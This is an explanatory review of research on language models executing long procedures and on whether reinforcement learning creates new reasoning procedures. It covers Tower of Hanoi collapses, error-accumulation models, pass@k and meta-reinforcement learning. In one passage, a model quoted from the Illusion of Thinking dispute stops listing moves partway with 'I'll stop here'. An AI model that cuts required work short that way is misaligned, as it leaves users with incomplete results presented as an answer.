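Unlike two-digit addition, a long procedure has to go step by step, and each step starts from the result of the last. Small error rates then matter a great deal. If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find how many steps a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

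$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has even odds of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps.

Researchers often test this with the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle starts with a stack of discs on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. The formula gives these chances of a perfect solution:

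| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

The table assumes that the error rate never changes, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that mistakes are never corrected. But a model that corrects its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. A model that misinterprets a rule will break it repeatedly, so its errors come in clusters. The error rate may also rise as the text gets longer or after a mistake.

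### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable size. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and Blocks World, a version of the block-stacking problem. In the third, Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two groups of checkers that face each other across one empty space. In the fourth, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. A program checked every move.

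In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs. Near this point, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. A model working through the procedure in its text would have needed to write more.

Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so the models only had to follow them. Performance didn't improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without the algorithms. This directly tests whether models can carry out a procedure they are given, and they failed on all but the smaller puzzles.

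*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen credits largely to the model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments were badly designed, partly because they limited output length. A move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to list the moves for twelve discs but not thirteen. The collapse came with far fewer discs, as Lawsen's revised version acknowledges, but models sometimes cut their lists short anyway. One wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

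In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came long before the end of the solution, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and within about the first 100 moves with ten. A list that only stopped early would have been correct up to the point where it stopped, so the objection that models cut their lists short can explain only some of the failures.

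Lawsen was right that the original study had counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. This shows that the models could state the algorithm, or at least recall a textbook version of it. But an ordinary interpreter would compute the 32,767 moves, so the test doesn't measure how well a model can carry out the algorithm itself.

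Occasional slips could explain many of the Tower of Hanoi failures, but the error rate would have to vary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If every move carried the same risk of error, the number of discs would not affect where the first error occurred.

Checker Jumping is harder to explain this way. With four checkers on each side, the puzzle takes only 24 moves, but accuracy had already collapsed at that size. A model that got each move right 83% of the time would complete all 24 about 1% of the time, so the models must have made mistakes often. Supplying the algorithm didn't help here either, although this puzzle's solution is probably less familiar than the Tower of Hanoi's. River Crossing is weaker evidence about execution because the models had to find the plan themselves, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect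 that larger versions are rare on the web.

### Errors that build up with length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another explanation for sudden collapses. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, with about 200,000 prompts in all. In their Tower of Hanoi task, the models had to list the first c moves for ten discs. The discs were labelled in random order, so a memorised solution would not help.

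The prompt gave a simple rule for choosing the disc, which was to write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

Accuracy also fell as problems got longer on two of the other tasks, which amount to running a short program step by step. In one, the model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by one given value and adds another. In the other, it finds the largest sum it can make from a list without using two neighbouring entries, and the prompt includes detailed pseudocode. For the list 3, 2, 7, 10, the largest sums after each entry are 3, 3, 10 and 13.

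Raju and Netrapalli suggest that attention is slightly inaccurate and picks up a little from irrelevant tokens. In a repetitive task the same few tokens keep recurring, so these small errors can push in the same direction and add up. The model outputs a wrong token when the total passes a threshold. If there are two independent directions in which the error can grow, their formula for accuracy reduces to

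$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate fitted to the data. Suppose accuracy at length 100 is 50%. The formula then gives a very different curve from independent errors:

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

Accuracy stays near 100% at first and then drops quickly as the number of steps grows, so a sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped following the procedure. Raju and Netrapalli found that a formula assuming independent errors fitted their results poorly, while their own formula fitted nearly all of them well. In their account, the noise is in the network's calculations rather than in the choice of tokens, which would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues ran it at temperature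 zero.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the curve. The formula has two adjustable constants, and a version in which the errors aren't aligned fits about as well. However, one practical prediction succeeded, which was that if attention confuses similar tokens, labelling them should help. Raju and Netrapalli told the models to turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying, so that 7869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and each digit was labelled with its place. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

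The formula failed completely in one case, plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different algorithms for different lengths. When they wrote a new prompt that required one particular digit-by-digit method and avoided the word "addition", the results followed the formula. If they are right, the model was selecting among algorithms without instructions to do so, though not very well. The evidence is only suggestive, because they inferred this from accuracy alone.

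### A model's own earlier mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. Each turn names one or more words, and the model has to add their numbers to a running total. If "river" is 12 and "stone" is −30, the totals after these two words are 12 and −18.

Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn when answering without written reasoning. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task didn't require any extra knowledge they might have.

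The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to control how many were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, which is an effect of the conversation's length. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history.

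Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues think this comes from next-token training, since a history full of mistakes makes another mistake a likely continuation. The effect resembles in-context learning, except that the bad examples come from the model itself.

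Qwen3 models with thinking turned on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. A simpler explanation may be that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped the non-thinking models, which supports this second explanation.

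Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 9,750 steps, low enough to solve a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi 90% of the time. But a model can add numbers in any order and in convenient groups, while each Tower of Hanoi move depends on where the discs are now. GPT-5's result shows how quickly execution improved in 2025, but its error rate on addition can't be applied directly to other procedures.

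### Tests of newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported similar collapses on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once puzzles passed a certain size. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and success on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

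Accuracy can collapse this abruptly even when a model follows a real algorithm, so the abruptness is weak evidence of brittle heuristics. They argue that such a model would get worse gradually, but they too estimate the chance of success as the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of the number of moves, and each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi doubles that number. A model that follows the algorithm perfectly, apart from one random slip per thousand moves, would solve 60% of nine-disc puzzles, 36% of ten-disc puzzles and 13% of eleven-disc puzzles. They define the collapse threshold as the size where accuracy falls most steeply, which for this model would be ten discs. The lack of transfer between puzzles is better evidence of brittle heuristics.

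A test is more informative if it records which part of a step goes wrong, as *LEAD* (2026) does for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The prompt supplies the optimal strategy, and the model writes both its move and the resulting position. A wrong move shows that the model misapplied the strategy, while a correct move with a wrong position shows that it updated the position incorrectly. *LEAD* also compares writing the whole solution in one response with restarting repeatedly from the current position, which keeps old steps from accumulating in the context.

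The models in these puzzle tests are no longer the strongest. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it had to choose long sequences of actions in unfamiliar settings. Nobody had given it a procedure to follow, so the score doesn't measure how accurately it carries out stated steps. But the failures of early-2025 models at eight discs don't establish that Astra would fail there too.

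### Inferring a program from its outputs

Following a stated program is different from working out which program produced some data. Ozelim and Zenil tested the second ability in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (August 2026). They compared models with the best possible predictor for small computer programs, as earlier experiments had done for linear functions.

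The programs run on a simple machine with a tape of 0s and 1s and five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, begin a loop and end a loop. Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs with up to 13 instructions and recorded what each one did. They gave shorter programs more weight. The ideal predictor is again a Bayesian average, here over the programs that fit the examples:

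$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{examples}) = \frac{\text{weight of fitting programs that give this output}}{\text{weight of all fitting programs}}$$

Suppose only two programs still fit, and the code for one is two bits shorter. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the ideal predictor gives its output a probability of 80% and the other program's output 20%.

Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 configurations of open and frontier models. In one task, the models received examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and had to predict its output for a new input. In another, they received a program's output one symbol at a time and had to predict whether a 0, a 1 or the end came next. The best configuration answered 92% of questions correctly. But of the 46 configurations whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the ideal predictor than a baseline that treats 0, 1 and the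 end as equally likely. Larger models were more accurate, but their probabilities were no closer to the ideal.

This doesn't make the models irrational, because the predictor is ideal only under certain assumptions about which programs are likely. The prompt stated only that one fixed program had produced the examples, without describing the machine or the weighting, and training on human text gives a model no particular reason to match those assumptions.

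As models saw more examples, they lost one correct answer for every two they gained. The ideal predictor lost only one for every nine and always recovered. The true program fits every example, so new examples can never rule it out. The ideal predictor therefore loses a correct answer only when an example eliminates wrong programs that happened to agree with the true one on that answer. The models lost correct answers much more often, which suggests that they often hadn't settled on the true program even when they answered correctly.

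### Whether the written steps produced the answer

As with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition, a correct record of a procedure doesn't show that the model got its answer by following that procedure. One way to check is to test models without written reasoning. In the running-total task, none of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested this way could manage more than six additions in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, did more than 100, so the written reasoning must have helped.

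Models may not need to write out their steps for shorter problems. *Think Fast* (2026) tests frontier models on tasks without a chain of thought, including 340 Tower of London puzzles. The solver must rearrange three coloured balls on pegs in the fewest possible moves, which range from one to seven. If a model can find a seven-move solution without a chain of thought, the steps it writes out for a similar puzzle are not necessarily how it found the answer.

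Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, examined when a model settles on its answer. They stopped Qwen3 models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. For the 4-billion-weight model, the answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote about 760 more tokens on average. Stopping early could save about 500 tokens per question while lowering accuracy by 2%.

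The result shows that on many ordinary questions, small models write long explanations for answers that they could have given immediately. It does not show that the rest of the reasoning served no purpose. The experiment included tasks such as choosing which tool to use, where the answer almost never changed and a model may need no reasoning at all. In a multiple-choice question with four options, even a random first guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time. A model might also use later steps to check its answer, which matters when it finds a mistake.

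Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested counting in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* by hiding records in long passages and asking models how many there were. On short passages without reasoning, median accuracy across twelve groups of open models fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

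Shan and colleagues then examined the internal workings of Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma 4 model. Without reasoning, certain attention heads attended to all the records at once just before the model answered. With reasoning, the model listed the records one by one, and just before each item, certain heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage. The internal representations of the count were also much clearer with reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier identified the current count from them correctly 98% of the time with reasoning and 46% without.

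Interventions on the network suggested that the model used this list to update an internal counter, so writing the list was part of the procedure. But the model kept a count even when it didn't number the items. A reader could see which records the model had found, but not the running total in its activations.

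## Whether reinforcement learning creates procedures the model did not have

A model trained on search traces can learn only the procedures in those traces, or some mixture of them. Reinforcement learning rewards a result without specifying how to reach it, so it could in principle produce a procedure that nobody wrote down. Researchers disagree about whether this has happened in language models, partly because of a measurement that doesn't distinguish a new procedure from an old one that has become more reliable.

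### Rewarding the result

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe text generation as a series of decisions, one for each token. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest training rule moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

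where π is the policy, x is the prompt, the y's are the tokens and G is the reward. A correct answer makes every token that led to it more probable, including the tokens that chose a branch or abandoned one.

Suppose a model attempts the puzzle 4, 7, 8, 8 many times, and in some attempts it reaches two numbers that cannot lead to a solution and goes back to an earlier state. If those attempts succeed more often than the others, training makes going back more likely, probably on other puzzles too. Training adjusts only token probabilities, but over thousands of problems this amounts to a search over ways of solving them.

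The rule can't reinforce text that the model never produces. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples 64 attempts, there is a 94% chance that all of them fail, in which case the update is zero. So reinforcement learning has to start from something the model already does occasionally. On Countdown, Moon and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their model after they had fine-tuned it on repaired searches, but didn't help models fine-tuned only on their own successful searches.

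### Learning how to explore

In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train a policy over many tasks so that its behaviour within each task is itself a learning procedure. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, did this with recurrent networks that receive their own last action and its reward as input. In RL², the network's memory carries over from one episode of a task to the next and starts afresh with each new task. Leaving aside discounts on later rewards, training maximises

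$$J_{\mathrm{RL}^2} = \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\sum_{e=1}^{n} R_e\right]$$

where M is a randomly drawn task and R_e is the total reward in episode e. The formula has no term for exploration. The incentive is implicit, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because finding out about a task early brings more reward in later episodes.

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a variant called E-RL². The network still sees the rewards from the first p episodes, but they don't count in training:

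$$J_{\mathrm{E\text{-}RL}^2} = \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\sum_{e=p+1}^{n} R_e\right]$$

A choice between two slot machines, called a two-armed bandit, shows the difference. Machine A always pays 0.6. Machine B has a 30% chance of being a machine that pays 1 every time and a 70% chance of being one that never pays. The player has two episodes of one play each. A player who tries B first will stay with it if it pays and otherwise switch to A, so the second play has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

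| First play | Reward from first play | Reward from second play | Counted by RL² | Counted by E-RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.72 |

RL² favours A and never learns about B. E-RL² favours B because it doesn't count the loss on the first play. With four episodes, RL² would also favour B, by 2.46 to 2.4, because the later plays would make up for the loss. A is still the better choice for total winnings over two plays, so E-RL² isn't always better. It suits situations where losses during practice don't matter, which is roughly the position of a model that writes a long chain of thought and is rewarded only for its final answer.

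Stadie and colleagues tested both objectives in Krazy World, a grid game in which the effects of the coloured tiles change from one world to the next. The RL² agent would find one goal square and then stop exploring, while E-RL² had the best final results. Both did well in a set of mazes. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that ignoring early rewards leaves fewer rewards to learn from in training.

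The networks in these experiments began with no learning procedure, and some ended up with very good ones. With 10 slot machines and 100 plays, Duan and colleagues' network won 83.5 on average. Random play won 49.9, and an approximation of the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for a closely related problem, won 82.8. With 50 machines and 500 plays, the network won only 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins method. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, it matched that method's results, so the network could represent a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found.

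Wang and colleagues gave their network a problem in which getting information means giving up some immediate reward. One of ten slot machines pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh machine never pays more than 1, but the exact amount reveals which machine pays 5. With five plays, trying the ten machines in turn until one pays 5, then staying with it, earns 11 on average. Playing the eleventh machine once and then the best machine four times earns 20.55 on average, and the network learned to do this. Two standard bandit algorithms tested for comparison could not, because they cannot use one machine's payout to learn about another.

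A learned procedure can also differ in kind from the algorithm that trained it. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, each of two actions usually led to one place and occasionally to another, and one of the places gave a reward far more often. Suppose an action leads to its unusual place and brings a reward. A learner that only repeats rewarded actions will take the same action again. A learner that considers where the actions usually lead will switch, because the other action reaches that place more often. The network switched, although the algorithm that trained it was of the simpler kind. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern could have other explanations.

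These procedures suit the tasks the networks were trained on. A network trained on pairs of machines with linked payouts did worse when the payouts were independent. Because the networks had no earlier training, the experiments don't show what reinforcement learning adds to a language model already trained on a large part of the internet.

### Feedback from running code

In *RLEF* (2024), Gehring and colleagues used a similar setup for programming. The model writes a program, software runs it on some tests and adds the results and error messages to the context, and the model tries again. The reward depends only on whether the final program passes held-out tests, so the model can still be rewarded after a poor first attempt if it uses the feedback to improve the program.

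Reinforcement learning raised the score of a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights from 27.5% to 40.1% on the test set of CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. But when the trained and original models each had 100 attempts, the trained one led by only about 5 points, and its score was levelling off with more attempts while the original's was still rising. Xiang and colleagues judged in January 2025 that the evidence for new procedures was weak, based on results like this and the small gains from tuning the Stream of Search model.

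The number of attempts allowed during training also mattered. A model trained with one attempt per problem did worse than the original model when both could make many attempts, but a model trained with three did better than the original and kept improving when given more than three. This fits the idea that rewarding a whole series of attempts teaches a model to use feedback, which changes its behaviour even if the set of problems it can solve hardly grows.

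### What pass@k measures

The comparison at 100 attempts uses a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time, as in this invented example with two problems:

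| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models (the same models before that training) when each had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and generally overtook them. The trained models solved few problems that their base models couldn't, and most of their correct solutions already had a fairly high probability under the base models. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions did go beyond what their base models could solve. Yue and colleagues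 concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of solutions it tries.

This is good evidence about which answers a model can reach, but much weaker evidence about which procedures it has. Suppose a base model follows a procedure correctly 80% of the time at each step, and training raises this to 99%. On a problem with 20 steps, its success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 82%. The base model's pass@256 is already about 95%, so the ability seems to have existed before training. On a problem with 60 steps, the single-attempt success rate rises from almost nothing to 55%, and the base model's pass@256 is only 0.04%. Here training seems to have created a new ability, even though the model uses the same procedure on both problems.

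A high pass@k can also mislead in the opposite way, by counting lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' reasoning on hard problems by hand and found at least one valid solution for most of the problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning to be correct too. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead over the base model on AIME problems even when both had many attempts. The result depends on how well the judge can recognise bad reasoning, but it suggests that some of the base models' successes after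 many attempts were luck.

### Replies to the base-model result

One reply is that most studies stopped training too early. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weak. On some mathematics problems, where it was already strong, training narrowed the range of solutions, much as Yue and colleagues had described. The original model had already learned a good deal about how to search from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

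Sun and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose families of programming problems that a model never solved in a large number of attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions would have given the model nothing to learn from, so they first rewarded it for each test a program passed. After a long period with almost no full solutions, accuracy jumped to nearly 100% on some families. The jump may not mark a moment of discovery, because steady improvement can produce the same pattern. On a problem that requires 60 correct steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 90% leaves success below 1%, but raising it to 99% takes success to 55%.

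The tests on new problems are more informative about procedures. The trained models did well on variations within a problem family and on problems that recombined skills they had learned, but remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) reports the cleanest experiment, because Yuan and colleagues controlled which skills the model had beforehand. They taught it a set of invented functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to combine functions in new pairs and in longer chains than any in training. It could also combine skills in a different task if it already had the individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these abilities.

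Whether this counts as a new procedure depends on how "procedure" is defined. If a procedure is a reusable sequence of operations, a model acquires a new one when it learns to chain operations it already had and can do so on problems of a new length. Most useful algorithms are arrangements of simple operations in this sense. Yue and colleagues could accept the result and still maintain that the operations came from earlier training, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

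### Learning to search a hidden tree

Depth-first search combines exploring, remembering failures and backtracking. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) proves that a small transformer can learn to combine these operations from rewards alone.

The agent starts at the top of a tree it can't see, in which every node has either k children or none. One of the leaves, the nodes with no children, is the goal. At each step the agent learns which node it is at and whether that node is internal, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can move to the node's parent or any of its children, and it receives a reward only if it reaches the goal.

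The transformer has two attention heads. One looks up the actions already taken at the current node and lowers their scores. The other uses the node's label to favour going down from internal nodes and up from wrong leaves. With three children per node and some illustrative weights, the scores look like this:

| Situation | Untried child | Tried child | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New internal node | 2 | none | −6 |
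| One child tried | 2 | −58 | −6 |
| All three tried | none | −18 | −6 |
| Wrong leaf | −2 | none | 6 |

At an internal node, the label head gives a low score to going up. Once the agent has tried every child, the other head has pushed the scores of all the downward actions even lower, so going up has the highest total. The rule "go back when every child has failed" therefore results from adding the two heads' scores, and no single component of the network contains it.

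All the trainable weights start at zero, so the untrained agent picks actions at random. On a tree with one level and three children, it would find the goal about 28% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. On a tree with four levels, it would succeed well under 1% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore train first on trees with one level and then on trees with two.

After training on one level, the agent returns from wrong leaves and avoids repeating itself, but it doesn't reliably move back up from an internal node whose children have all failed. It must therefore choose the right branch on its first try at each upper level, so its success rate on a tree with l levels and k children per node is at most on the order of 1/k^(l−1). In the proof, the second stage freezes most of the weights and trains only the part that lowers the scores of tried actions. The agent then succeeds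 almost every time on trees with any number of levels up to a limit fixed in advance. In simulations with three children per node, training on one and two levels was enough for trees with four levels. The first stage took 1,000 iterations and the second took 49,600.

This is the clearest case in which reinforcement learning creates a search procedure that the network didn't have, and the procedure works beyond the sizes used in training. But the setting makes the discovery much easier than it would be for a language model:

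- Taking the same action twice at a node ends the episode without a reward, so the environment itself penalises repetition.
- Every node has a unique identity with its own perfectly distinct vector, so the agent can't confuse two states.
- The designers fixed in advance which kinds of information each head compares, leaving training to set the strengths.
- The main proof assumes that the goal is equally likely to be in any branch, that k is large, and that training uses exact average gradients instead of samples.

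A language model working on a mathematics problem has to detect for itself when two lines of argument are the same or when one has failed.

Yang and colleagues also considered goals that are more likely to be in some branches than in others. If reaching the goal sooner earns more reward, the best policy searches the most likely branches first, and reinforcement learning found this policy in their simulations. This supports Xiang and colleagues' case for putting the search inside the model, where a reward can change the order of exploration. When the goal is equally likely to be anywhere, every policy that always succeeds takes the same number of steps on average, so there is no better order to learn.

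### Larger training runs

Most of the controlled experiments used small models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, was an early test at scale. DeepSeek trained a very large base model with reinforcement learning and no worked examples of long reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to over 70%, its answers grew much longer, and it reconsidered its earlier steps more often. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reported that the base model already wrote such reconsiderations before any reinforcement learning, so training had made an occasional behavior frequent and, judging by the scores, useful, rather than creating a new procedure.

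*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to measure how performance grows with the amount of reinforcement learning. Performance followed an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while many others only helped a model approach it sooner. A plateau under one method therefore doesn't mark the limit of what reinforcement learning can do. However, the study measured success rates on problems like those in training, so a higher ceiling could still come from carrying out familiar procedures better.

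Yang, Jiang and colleagues find that research on language models also concentrates on a few algorithms that use the final reward to adjust the whole text. Researchers have done little testing of many established techniques for exploring and for working out which steps deserved the credit. Yue and colleagues' result is about the common algorithms and may not hold for methods that make a model try things it would otherwise almost never do.

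GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 show that it explores far more capably than any model in these studies. But those scores compare finished models, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning created that ability. Testing this would require giving the same games to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, with the same memory and number of attempts, and comparing how the two versions explore as well as how often they win.
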